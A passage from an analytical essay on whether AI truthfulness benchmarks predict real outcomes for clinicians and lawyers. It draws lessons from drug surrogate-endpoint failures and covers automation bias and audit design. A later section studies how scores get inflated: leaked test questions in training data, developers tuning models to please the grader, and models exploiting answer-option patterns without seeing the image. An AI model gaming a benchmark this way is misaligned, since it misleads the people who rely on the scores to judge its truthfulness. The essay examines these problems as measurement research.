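Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case, with an R² of 0.72 for one group of changes and 0.02 for the other. Combining the groups gave an R² of 0.27, which describes neither group. A rule based on the combined data, with a 5% risk limit, approved about a tenth of the changes in the weak group, and 10.6% of those approved changes failed to improve the outcome. A rule based on the weak group alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an experiment.

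Nubank's results for other agents suggest that this is a practical concern. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debt, test failures fell by only 3.5 points, yet satisfaction rose by 40. For an agent that answers questions about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by about 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. The tests differed between agents, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the ratio of satisfaction gain to test gain for one agent would not have predicted the result for the other.

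A team should therefore define its classes of changes before looking at the data. It can then check whether the fitted line has the same slope in each class and predicts the results of changes left out of the fit. Medical statisticians face the same problem with drugs that work in different ways, and *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* develops models in which the relationship can vary between classes of treatment. These checks work only for groups the team has thought to separate. When Schultzberg made a fifth of the changes a hidden, weaker group, 26% of approved changes failed to improve the outcome, although the approval rule was supposed to limit such failures to 10%.

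### Why approved changes need random audits

A team that approves changes with large score gains without testing them may still run experiments on changes with middling scores. The results of those experiments can look normal even when large score gains no longer bring any benefit. Schultzberg proves that the data from these experiments are compatible with any failure rate among the approved changes, from 0 to 100%.

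In a simulation of this problem, a team considers 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, true score gains beyond 2 points slightly harm users instead of helping them, as might happen if developers had learned to please the grader. The team still approves about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now fail to improve the outcome, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the changes that still go through experiments detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

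Outcome experiments on a random sample of the approved changes can detect this problem. If the rule is working, the approved changes in the customer-support example should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, so a clearly lower average is a sign that the rule may be failing. When the simulated team ran these experiments on 40% of its approved changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within three or four periods. The experiments don't delay releases, because each one can run while most users already have the new version.

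The simulated team needed roughly 27 audits to notice the problem (40% of 19 approvals per period, over 3.5 periods). A hospital network that considers ten model changes a year and approves 14% of them would have only one or two approvals a year to audit, so it could take nearly 20 years to collect that many audits even if it audited every approval. Only an organization that sees changes at many hospitals, such as a large software vendor or a regulator, could audit on the scale that Schultzberg has in mind.

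### What medicine and law would need

No published collection of paired benchmark and outcome effects appears to exist for medicine or law. Meta's experiments come closest in size, but their outcome was engagement with a chatbot. Several individual studies in medicine could each contribute one data point.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), for example, contains a benchmark of medical safety and a randomized study in which 101 physicians worked on cases with and without AI. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies covering six clinical settings, such as the diagnosis of melanoma, and reports results for the model alone, the clinician alone and the two together. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than unaided clinicians but worse than the model alone. Part of the model's advantage evidently did not carry over to the clinicians' decisions, and a collection of paired effects would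 show how much of a further gain in the model's accuracy does. Six settings are too few to estimate that, and the studies tested how well cases were judged rather than whether false statements were avoided.

The easiest way to build a collection would be to look up the benchmark score of each model used in existing trials of clinicians with and without a language model, and see whether trials of higher-scoring models found larger benefits. There may soon be enough trials to do this. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the risk of publication bias was substantial. A larger benefit in one trial might therefore be due mostly to easier cases rather than a better model. These trials also compare AI with no AI, whereas a hospital considering an update wants to compare a new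 model with an old one.

*Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* notes that researchers with too few trials can sometimes treat each hospital in a trial as a separate trial. Ensor and Weir did this with a study of 2,876 stroke patients at 94 hospitals. They found that blood clots or death within 30 days were a poor surrogate for disability at six months, with a trial-level R² of 0.19. This would not work with a fixed benchmark, because the new model's score gain would be the same at every hospital, and fitting a line requires gains of different sizes. To get gains that vary, the hospitals would have to grade the answers their own clinicians received, which brings back the problem of correlated errors. Even then, they would learn how one update worked in different places but little about the next update.

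This test needs many separate changes. Going by Ensor and Weir's simulations, about 30 paired studies would be enough to tell a strong benchmark from a weak one. To approve updates on the score alone, a hospital would want something like the 100 to 400 past changes in Schultzberg's simulations. OpenAI's main line of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra includes six such changes. Including other companies' models, new prompts and new search tools would add changes faster, but it would mix changes that may not belong together.

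The required size of each study depends on how much the effects differ between changes. If clinicians make the right decision about 90% of the time and the true effects vary by about 1 percentage point, a standard error of 1 point would be adequate, which requires about 1,800 queries per version. Thirty studies would then need about 108,000 queries, which a large hospital network could manage. If the effects vary by only 0.3 points, as in the customer-support example, each study needs 20,000 queries per version, for a total of 1.2 million. Both totals assume independent queries, so they are too low when each clinician asks many questions.

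A company that sells research software to law firms could probably build such a collection sooner, because it makes many changes, serves many firms, and can easily check the citations in finished briefs. But when an outcome is that easy to check, a firm can measure it directly and has little need for a surrogate. A validated benchmark would be far more useful for advice on leases, wills or tax, but collecting even the first pair of effects there would take years.

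## Whether a better score can come with worse outcomes

Few hospitals will ever have 30 paired studies to consult, so most will approve an update on the assumption that a better score can't do harm. Drug researchers have learned not to assume this. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse.

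The invented hospital, whose model improved from 80% to 90% accuracy, needs only one change to produce this paradox. Clinicians still make the right decision after 95% of correct answers. But suppose they come to trust the new version so much that they decide rightly after only 20% of its wrong answers, compared with 60% for the old version. Right decisions then fall from 88.0% to 87.5%:

$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.875$$

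Clinicians make slightly more wrong decisions even though the model makes half as many mistakes. The model's wrong answers fall from 20 to 10 per 100 questions, but the share of them that leads to a wrong decision doubles from 40% to 80%, so they still lead to 8 wrong decisions. Clinicians also make a wrong decision after 5% of correct answers, so the 10 additional correct answers raise the total from 12 to 12.5 wrong decisions per 100 questions.

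The update does no good on balance if clinicians decide rightly after only 25% of the new version's wrong answers. For a new version with accuracy *a*, this break-even point is

$$w^* = \frac{0.88 - 0.95\,a}{1 - a}$$

| Accuracy of the new version | Break-even rate of right decisions after a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 82% | 56% |
| 85% | 48% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 92.6% | 0% |

Small gains are the easiest to lose. If accuracy rises by only 2 points, the benefit disappears when clinicians catch 56% of errors instead of 60%, a drop nobody on the ward would notice. If accuracy rises above 92.6%, the update improves decisions even if clinicians catch no errors.

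Even a highly accurate model can make outcomes worse if people who used to check everything start checking less. Suppose a law firm files 10,000 citations a year. Its old model invents 40 of them, but the lawyers look up every citation, so none of the invented ones reaches a court. The new model invents only 10, but the lawyers trust it more and look up only half of the citations, so about five invented ones reach a court.

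How often a better score comes with a worse outcome depends on the kind of change. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on a measure by Elliott and colleagues, the probability that the next treatment will improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome. In Schultzberg's hypothetical example of a customer-support agent, where the trial-level R² is 0.6, this probability is about 12%, which means that about one in five of the changes that truly raise the score would worsen the outcome. Many of those harms would be tiny. Reversals can happen even with a high R² if the average change has almost no effect on the outcome, and a low R² is less worrying if nearly every change helps a lot.

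### Irregular heartbeats, bone density and blood sugar

The best-known reversal in medicine involves heart attack survivors. Those who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppress the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers randomly assigned 1,727 patients to an active drug or a placebo only after one of three drugs had suppressed their extra beats, which were the surrogate for the risk of sudden death.

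Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). That is one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen one or two deaths, when fewer than one would be expected on a placebo, and would have had little reason to suspect the drug. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about as common in both groups, so watching for milder problems wouldn't have helped either. The researchers could not explain how the drugs killed people.

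Fluoride treatment for osteoporosis also improved a surrogate measure, bone density, while increasing some fractures. *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women* (Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues) describes a four-year trial in which 202 women with osteoporosis took sodium fluoride or a placebo, along with calcium. Fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spine fractures against 136 on the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere against 24, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The new bone was probably weaker, and density in the shaft of the forearm fell. *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000) pooled several trials and found that higher doses caused more fractures outside the spine without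 reducing fractures in the spine.

But bone density is a good surrogate for fractures with other drugs. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* (Cummings and Kritchevsky, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, in which gains in hip density predicted reductions in hip fractures with an R² of 0.73. Someone who had validated bone density on those drugs and then used it to judge fluoride would have harmed patients. This is the best medical argument for defining the class of changes narrowly.

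Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, is a less clear-cut case. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) recounts that US and European regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 because short trials had shown that it lowered blood sugar and HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar over the preceding months. About ten years later, *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported the results of a large trial of its effects on the heart, which followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. HbA1c was still lower with rosiglitazone after five years, but 321 patients on it died of cardiovascular causes or went to hospital with them, against 323 on the comparison drugs (hazard ratio 0.99). Heart failure led to hospital admission or death for 61 patients on rosiglitazone, against 29 on the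 comparison drugs.

So the drug did not provide the general benefit and brought a specific harm. It is less certain whether it also raised overall cardiovascular risk. A later analysis of individual patient data from 33 trials, covered in AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk*, found a 33% increase in the odds of a combined outcome, but that outcome included heart failure, so it partly counts the harm that Home and colleagues had already found.

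*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which tested the target rather than a particular drug. Researchers randomly assigned 10,251 high-risk patients to standard treatment or to intensive treatment that aimed for a normal HbA1c. After a year, the median HbA1c was 7.5% with standard treatment and 6.4% with intensive treatment. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early because more patients were dying on it than on standard treatment.

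| Outcome | Intensive | Standard | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) |
| Death from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |

Later accounts often confuse these two results. For example, Cummings and Kritchevsky write that intensive treatment increased cardiovascular events, but the trial found slightly fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance. Deaths did increase, including deaths from cardiovascular causes. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the difference in deaths from all causes had faded by nine years, although cardiovascular deaths were still 20% more common in the intensive group.

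*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with a similar trial, ADVANCE. The intensive groups in both trials ended at a median HbA1c of 6.4%. Deaths rose by 22% in ACCORD and fell by a statistically insignificant 7% in ADVANCE, even though blood sugar differed more between ACCORD's two groups. The same value of a surrogate can evidently accompany different outcomes, depending on who the patients are and how their doctors lowered their blood sugar.

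### Larger effects on surrogates

Surrogates exaggerate a treatment's benefit more often than they make a harmful treatment look helpful. Ciani and colleagues cite a comparison in which benefits were larger in trials with a surrogate as their main outcome than in trials that measured how patients felt, functioned or survived. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.46, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 2.04. If a treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.2 in a trial of the second kind, it would multiply them by about 1.75 in a comparable trial with a surrogate.

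The trials tested different treatments, so some of the difference may come from which treatments researchers chose to study with surrogates. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* tried to follow the same drugs from approval onwards. It also found larger effects on surrogates, but included only three later trials that measured outcomes that mattered to patients.

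A valid surrogate can still produce a ratio like this. In the original hospital example, where all four of Prentice's criteria hold, the odds ratio is 2.25 for accuracy and 1.47 for right decisions. The ratio of the two is 1.53, so a buyer who read the gain in accuracy as a gain in decisions would overstate the benefit by that factor, even with a valid benchmark.

### When people catch fewer errors

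MacCormick and colleagues summarize three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. The questions are whether there are harmful direct effects, whether there is confounding, and whether the effects fall on different people. If the answer to each is "probably not", the paradox is unlikely. An answer of "probably" doesn't prove that the surrogate will fail, and all the answers depend on judgement about how the treatment works.

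A direct effect is one that reaches the patient without passing through the surrogate. Rosiglitazone probably had one on the heart, separate from its effect on blood sugar. A new software version can also have a direct effect, by changing how people treat its answers.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

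| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two less experienced groups were below the 25% at which the invented hospital's update stops helping. This does not establish that the paradox is common, because the experiment compares correct and wrong suggestions from a single system, while the paradox requires people to catch fewer errors from a more accurate system than from a less accurate one. Every radiologist also saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so there is no way to tell whether they would have been more careful without them.

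*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial tested whether wrong advice from a language model would hurt physicians' diagnoses even when they were free to ignore it. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. One group got advice without errors, and the other got advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their training evidently did not fully protect them. But both groups had a model to consult, so the trial doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse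 than they would have done alone.

An experiment with 223 health professionals did have such a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct advice made accurate decisions ten times as likely (presumably ten times the odds, unless fewer than one decision in ten was right to begin with), while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. It adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. When a model takes on harder questions, people may therefore be less likely to catch its errors, even though their checks matter most there.

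Most of these results come from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested conditions closer to practice, giving physicians suggestions while they interviewed a simulated patient, and also found signs of overreliance.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for traces of a chatbot's assessments in physicians' notes. A classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians don't seem to have copied the chatbot, but this doesn't show that they caught its mistakes. If they hardly used its output, it could have done little to mislead or help them.

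Errors can also become harder to catch even if clinicians stay just as careful, because a better model may lose its obvious mistakes first. Suppose the old version gives 20 wrong answers per 100, half of them absurd and half plausible. Clinicians make the right decision after 95% of the absurd answers and 25% of the plausible ones, so the average is still 60%. If the new version eliminates only the absurd answers, clinicians make the right decision after just 25% of the remaining errors, which is the break-even point. Patients gain nothing from the halved error rate because clinicians were already catching the errors that disappeared.

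Fixing obvious mistakes can't by itself make outcomes worse, since a correct answer is at least as useful as one that everyone recognizes as wrong. Outcomes would get worse only if clinicians began to miss errors they used to catch, or if the model began to present its remaining errors more convincingly. The second is quite possible, because a newer model may support a wrong diagnosis with a better argument. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that studies of AI assistance mostly check whether the diagnosis is correct and neglect how the explanation influences physicians. Asking the model for reasons doesn't reliably help, because explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

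A fairly small experiment could show whether better models make people less careful. Researchers would have one group of clinicians work with a system that is right 80% of the time and another group work with a system that is right 90% of the time, then show both groups the same wrong answers. About 100 wrong answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in right decisions from 60% to 40%, though the experiment would need somewhat more wrong answers if each clinician sees several. Because the researchers would plant the errors, they wouldn't have to wait for a good model to make them.

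### When stronger hospitals use stronger models

A surrogate can also be correlated with good outcomes without causing them. People with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. But raising HDL artificially has not consistently lowered that risk, as Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. One plausible explanation is that exercise and other healthy habits raise HDL and also protect the heart in other ways.

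With AI, the confounder may be the organization. A large teaching hospital can afford the newest model, and it also has pharmacists who review prescriptions and specialists to call at night. Suppose these are the shares of right decisions that each version would produce in two invented hospitals:

| | With the old version | With the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital | 94% | 93% |
| Small hospital | 86% | 85% |

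If the teaching hospital has the new version and the small hospital has the old one, a vendor comparing its customers will find 93% against 86% and may advertise a 7-point benefit. If the small hospital then upgrades, its figure falls by a point, to 85%. Law firms could easily make the same mistake, since the firms that pay for the best research tools probably also have more associates to check a brief.

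Differences between users can produce the same pattern within one organization. A careful clinician describes the patient more fully and gets more correct answers from the AI, but would have decided well anyway.

Randomly assigning the versions within each hospital removes the difference between organizations. But it doesn't remove confounding between the score and the outcome of a particular case, as in the earlier drug alert example.

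### When the gain and the harm fall on different questions

VanderWeele's last question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. There may be a hint of something like this in ACCORD. NEJM Clinician reports that the extra deaths occurred in only some of the intensively treated patients and that low blood sugar explained few of those deaths. But according to MDedge, no obvious cause clearly accounts for the deaths, so they are weak evidence for any particular explanation.

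A model change can also raise the overall score while increasing harm, if it improves answers to routine questions but worsens answers to the rare ones that cause most of the harm. Suppose clinicians ask 100,000 questions a year. 95,000 are routine, and one wrong answer in 1,000 harms a patient. The other 5,000 are on topics such as chemotherapy doses in kidney failure, and one wrong answer in 10 harms a patient. The old version answers 80% of both kinds correctly. The new version answers 92% of the routine questions correctly, but only 70% of the dangerous ones.

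| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, routine | 19,000 | 7,600 |
| Wrong answers, dangerous | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All wrong answers | 20,000 | 9,100 |
| Patients harmed | 119 | about 158 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to almost 91%, but a third more patients are harmed. If accuracy on the dangerous questions had stayed at 80%, errors would have fallen by more than half, but the number of patients harmed would have fallen only from 119 to about 108.

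This kind of reversal is easier to prevent than a change in people's habits. The answers are already graded, so a developer can publish separate results for the questions on which errors are most dangerous. But the test needs enough of those questions. If they made up 5% of a 3,000-question benchmark, there would be only 150, too few to reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues calculate the risk of the paradox separately for different groups of patients, because a new trial may enrol more of those at highest risk than earlier trials did. A hospital faces the same problem when it extends a model's use from specialists to trainees. In the mammogram experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right less than half as often as very experienced ones.

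### How far the analogy holds

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly object that CAST and fluoride appear in nearly every discussion of surrogates because they went so badly wrong, while successful surrogates get less attention. Ayupova and colleagues mention that lower HIV viral load reliably predicts slower progression to AIDS, and that lower LDL cholesterol stands in for a lower risk of heart attack. They also cite a US Food and Drug Administration figure that validated surrogates supported 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012. HbA1c is still an accepted surrogate for diabetes drugs, despite rosiglitazone and ACCORD.

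This evidence doesn't show how often surrogates fail. It could overstate the rate because memorable failures get more attention, or understate it because nobody looked for other failures. Researchers discovered the harm in CAST only because they tested drugs that seemed to work in a trial with thousands of patients, and many surrogates never get such a test. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials from 2005 and 2006 in which 107 used a surrogate as the main outcome, and only a third of those discussed whether anyone had validated it.

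A stronger objection is that a false answer is much closer to harm than a laboratory value is. Many physiological steps separate an extra heartbeat from a death, and the drugs in CAST affected them in ways the researchers could not trace. When an answer gives the wrong dose, a nurse may be the only person who could catch the error before it poisons the patient. It is hard to think of a hidden mechanism through which more correct answers would hurt patients the way encainide did. The plausible causes of harm are what people do with the answers and which errors remain, and a hospital can observe both.

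This objection is strongest when the score counts errors in the hospital's own work. It is weaker for a closed-book test that asks about historical dates, which measures patient outcomes about as indirectly as a laboratory value does.

The medical failures are good evidence that an update can raise a model's score and still worsen outcomes, even when the two are strongly linked, but they provide little evidence of how often this will happen. Although automation bias is well documented, experiments have not yet shown that people check a model's answers less as it improves, which the most plausible version of the paradox requires. The danger is greatest when the gain is small and people had been catching most of the errors. Where nobody checks the answers, a better model can't reduce checking, so a better score on the same work is much more likely to mean fewer harmed patients, provided that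 the remaining errors are no more dangerous than the ones that disappeared.

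## Whether the scores still measure truthfulness once models are tuned to them

Comparing score gains with outcome gains is only worthwhile if the score is a sound measurement. Drug researchers rarely worry about this with blood pressure, because nobody designs a drug to change the cuff's reading without changing the blood pressure itself. AI developers, however, use benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to keep, and they can train the model on similar questions. A score can then rise because the model has become better at the test, without becoming more truthful elsewhere.

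Test designers distinguish construct validity from predictive validity. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to, here truthfulness, and predictive validity if its scores forecast a later result, such as clinicians' decisions. It can have one without the other. A test of obscure dates might predict clinical results for years because the strongest models do well at both, then stop predicting them once a developer trains a model on dates.

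A flaw in a benchmark distorts a measured gain mainly when it affects one version of the model more than the other. If it affects both equally, most of it cancels out when we subtract the old score from the new one.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so if the test counts only correct answers, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining, which earns 0. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and make about 3,640 false statements.

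Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in a 2025 preprint that benchmarks reward models for guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit when the search finds nothing.

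The usual remedy is to take off points for errors. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is more than the 0 points for abstaining only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Penalties vary widely. Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination used in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), takes off a quarter of a point, whereas *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that search documents before answering, takes off four.

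| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Plain accuracy |
| 0.25 | 20% | Med-HALT |
| 1 | 50% | Net score on AA-Omniscience |
| 4 | 80% | *Why RAGs Hallucinate* |
| 9 | 90% | A strict rule suggested in the 2025 preprint |

Med-HALT penalizes wrong answers so lightly that guessing at random among four options, which is right 25% of the time, still gains points on average. A model tuned to maximize its net score on AA-Omniscience would answer whenever it was more than 50% sure, and that threshold is far too low for questions about drug doses.

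### Telling the model the penalty

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest telling the model how the test will penalize errors, which they call an "open rubric". This would test whether a model abstains more when errors are penalized more heavily. They want existing benchmarks to adopt it because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

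Models so far respond poorly to rules that tell them to abstain below a set confidence level. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. When the prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", that rate rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was correct.

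When the models had to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, so when they abstained 91% of the time they were withholding many correct answers. Without the extra line, all 12 did worse at the 75% threshold than a model that always abstains. Larger models do somewhat better. The four leading models in the *Nature* paper abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that they too scored below a model that always abstains at thresholds of 75% and 90%. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (2026), which also states the payoffs in the prompt, found that models respond far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

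The jump from 20% to 91% is the most worrying result for a hospital. One line in the test prompt can make the same model look reckless or extremely cautious, and clinicians don't type that line. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* avoids this problem by not telling the systems about the penalty, so it measures how readily each product abstains as sold, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know.

### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

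Many benchmarks are public, so their questions often end up in models' training data. Suppose a model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly, and 10% of the questions then leak into the training data of its successor, which gets all of those right. The score rises to 64% (0.9 × 60 + 10), although the new model is no better on the other questions. This kind of flaw is dangerous because it raises only the new model's score.

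The developers of the models had published their training data, so Moon could check it for leaked test questions. Moon found 86, and removing them changed none of the main conclusions. Outsiders can't run the same check on the leading commercial models because their training data is secret.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that SimpleQA's creators estimated about 3% of its questions to be faulty. This hardly matters when models score 50%. But GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with web search, leaving only 4.9% of its answers marked wrong or missing, and up to three-fifths of those may be faults in the test. Even a perfectly truthful model would score only about 97%. A model that scored 99% would be matching some of the key's mistakes, which would suggest that it had learned the key.

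### Correct answers without the image

Models can also exploit patterns in a test without having seen the exact questions. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image, then removed the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, still slightly above GPT-4o's accuracy *with* the images (66.9%).

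Some of those questions can reasonably be answered from the text. So the researchers picked out 175 that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, where random guessing would give 20%. They made several further changes to these questions:

| Test | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the image | 66.3% |
| Without the image | 37.7% |
| Without the image, answer options in a new order | 32.0% |
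| Without the image, all wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% |

Irrelevant options should make a question easier, and in the last row they raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9% when it had the image. Without the image, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had probably been using learned associations between the question and its usual options.

GPT-4o had by far the lowest score without the images, 3.4%, because it often refused to answer, even though refusing is the right response when a crucial image is missing.

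In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, so reliance on shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. They also found that newer models still did better under the stricter conditions, so the progress was real, though smaller than it appeared from the headline scores.

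These results apply mainly to multiple-choice tests. A benchmark that asks for a date or a written answer has no list of options to exploit, although a model may still have memorized the answer.

### Why medical models may hallucinate more

The evidence so far suggests that training a model further on medical data makes it less truthful about medicine. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* compared seven general models with four medical ones. The median general model gave answers free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the median medical model. The estimated difference was 25.2 points, with a 95% interval from 18.7 to 31.3.

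The general models included some of the strongest available, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap may come more from their overall ability than from any harm done by medical training. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) made a fairer comparison between models of the same size that read medical images. The general model LLaVA-1.5 answered 40.3% of 1,000 questions correctly, while the medical model LLaVA-Med answered 7.5% correctly. Among smaller models, the general model Qwen3-VL scored 64.2% and the medical model MedGemma scored 27.0%.

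The scores for each type of question are more informative than the totals. MedGemma was 14 points behind Qwen3-VL on ordinary questions about an image (51.2% against 64.8%), but 72 points behind on questions that contained a false assumption (2.4% against 74.8%). A buyer who saw only the scores on ordinary questions would have missed most of the difference. The two models come from different developers, so medical training can't be the only explanation.

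*MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer trade-off in older models for chest X-rays. Some specialized models did well on standard tasks such as detecting an abnormality, but they were more likely than general models to confidently answer questions about an unrelated image. Further training had apparently raised their usual scores but made them worse at detecting that something was wrong with the question. A current medical model might not have this weakness, but a buyer should test for it.

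### Long conversations

Most factuality benchmarks use single short questions. HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, uses conversations that start from 950 questions, with 250 on legal cases, 250 on medical guidelines, 250 on research and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. An AI grader looks up each source, reads the full text where it can, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

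To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each field except coding, where they used all 200. The table gives hallucination rates for the two strongest models they tested with and without web search.

| | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
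| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

These rates are much higher than SimpleQA's results would suggest. A true claim with a bad citation counts as a hallucination, so the rates don't mean that Opus 4.5 was wrong 60% of the time. The average also mixes two denominators, because the first three columns give the share of claims that were hallucinated and the coding column gives the share of responses with at least one hallucination.

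Search helped most in medicine and research. In law it helped Opus 4.5 only moderately and GPT-5.2 not at all. Search prevented invented sources better than it prevented false accounts of real ones. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of the claims. A lawyer who checks only that a cited case exists would not notice that the case doesn't support the claim.

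In HalluHard, hallucinations became more common as conversations went on, except in coding, where follow-up questions tended to be narrower. Models build on their own mistakes, with between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappearing later. A single-question test can't detect this. But HalluHard's questions also cover more obscure subjects and require longer answers than SimpleQA's, so conversation length accounts for only part of the gap between the two benchmarks' results.

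The published results stop at models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may do considerably better, because newer and larger models generally hallucinated less than older and smaller ones from the same company.

### A grader that treats two versions differently

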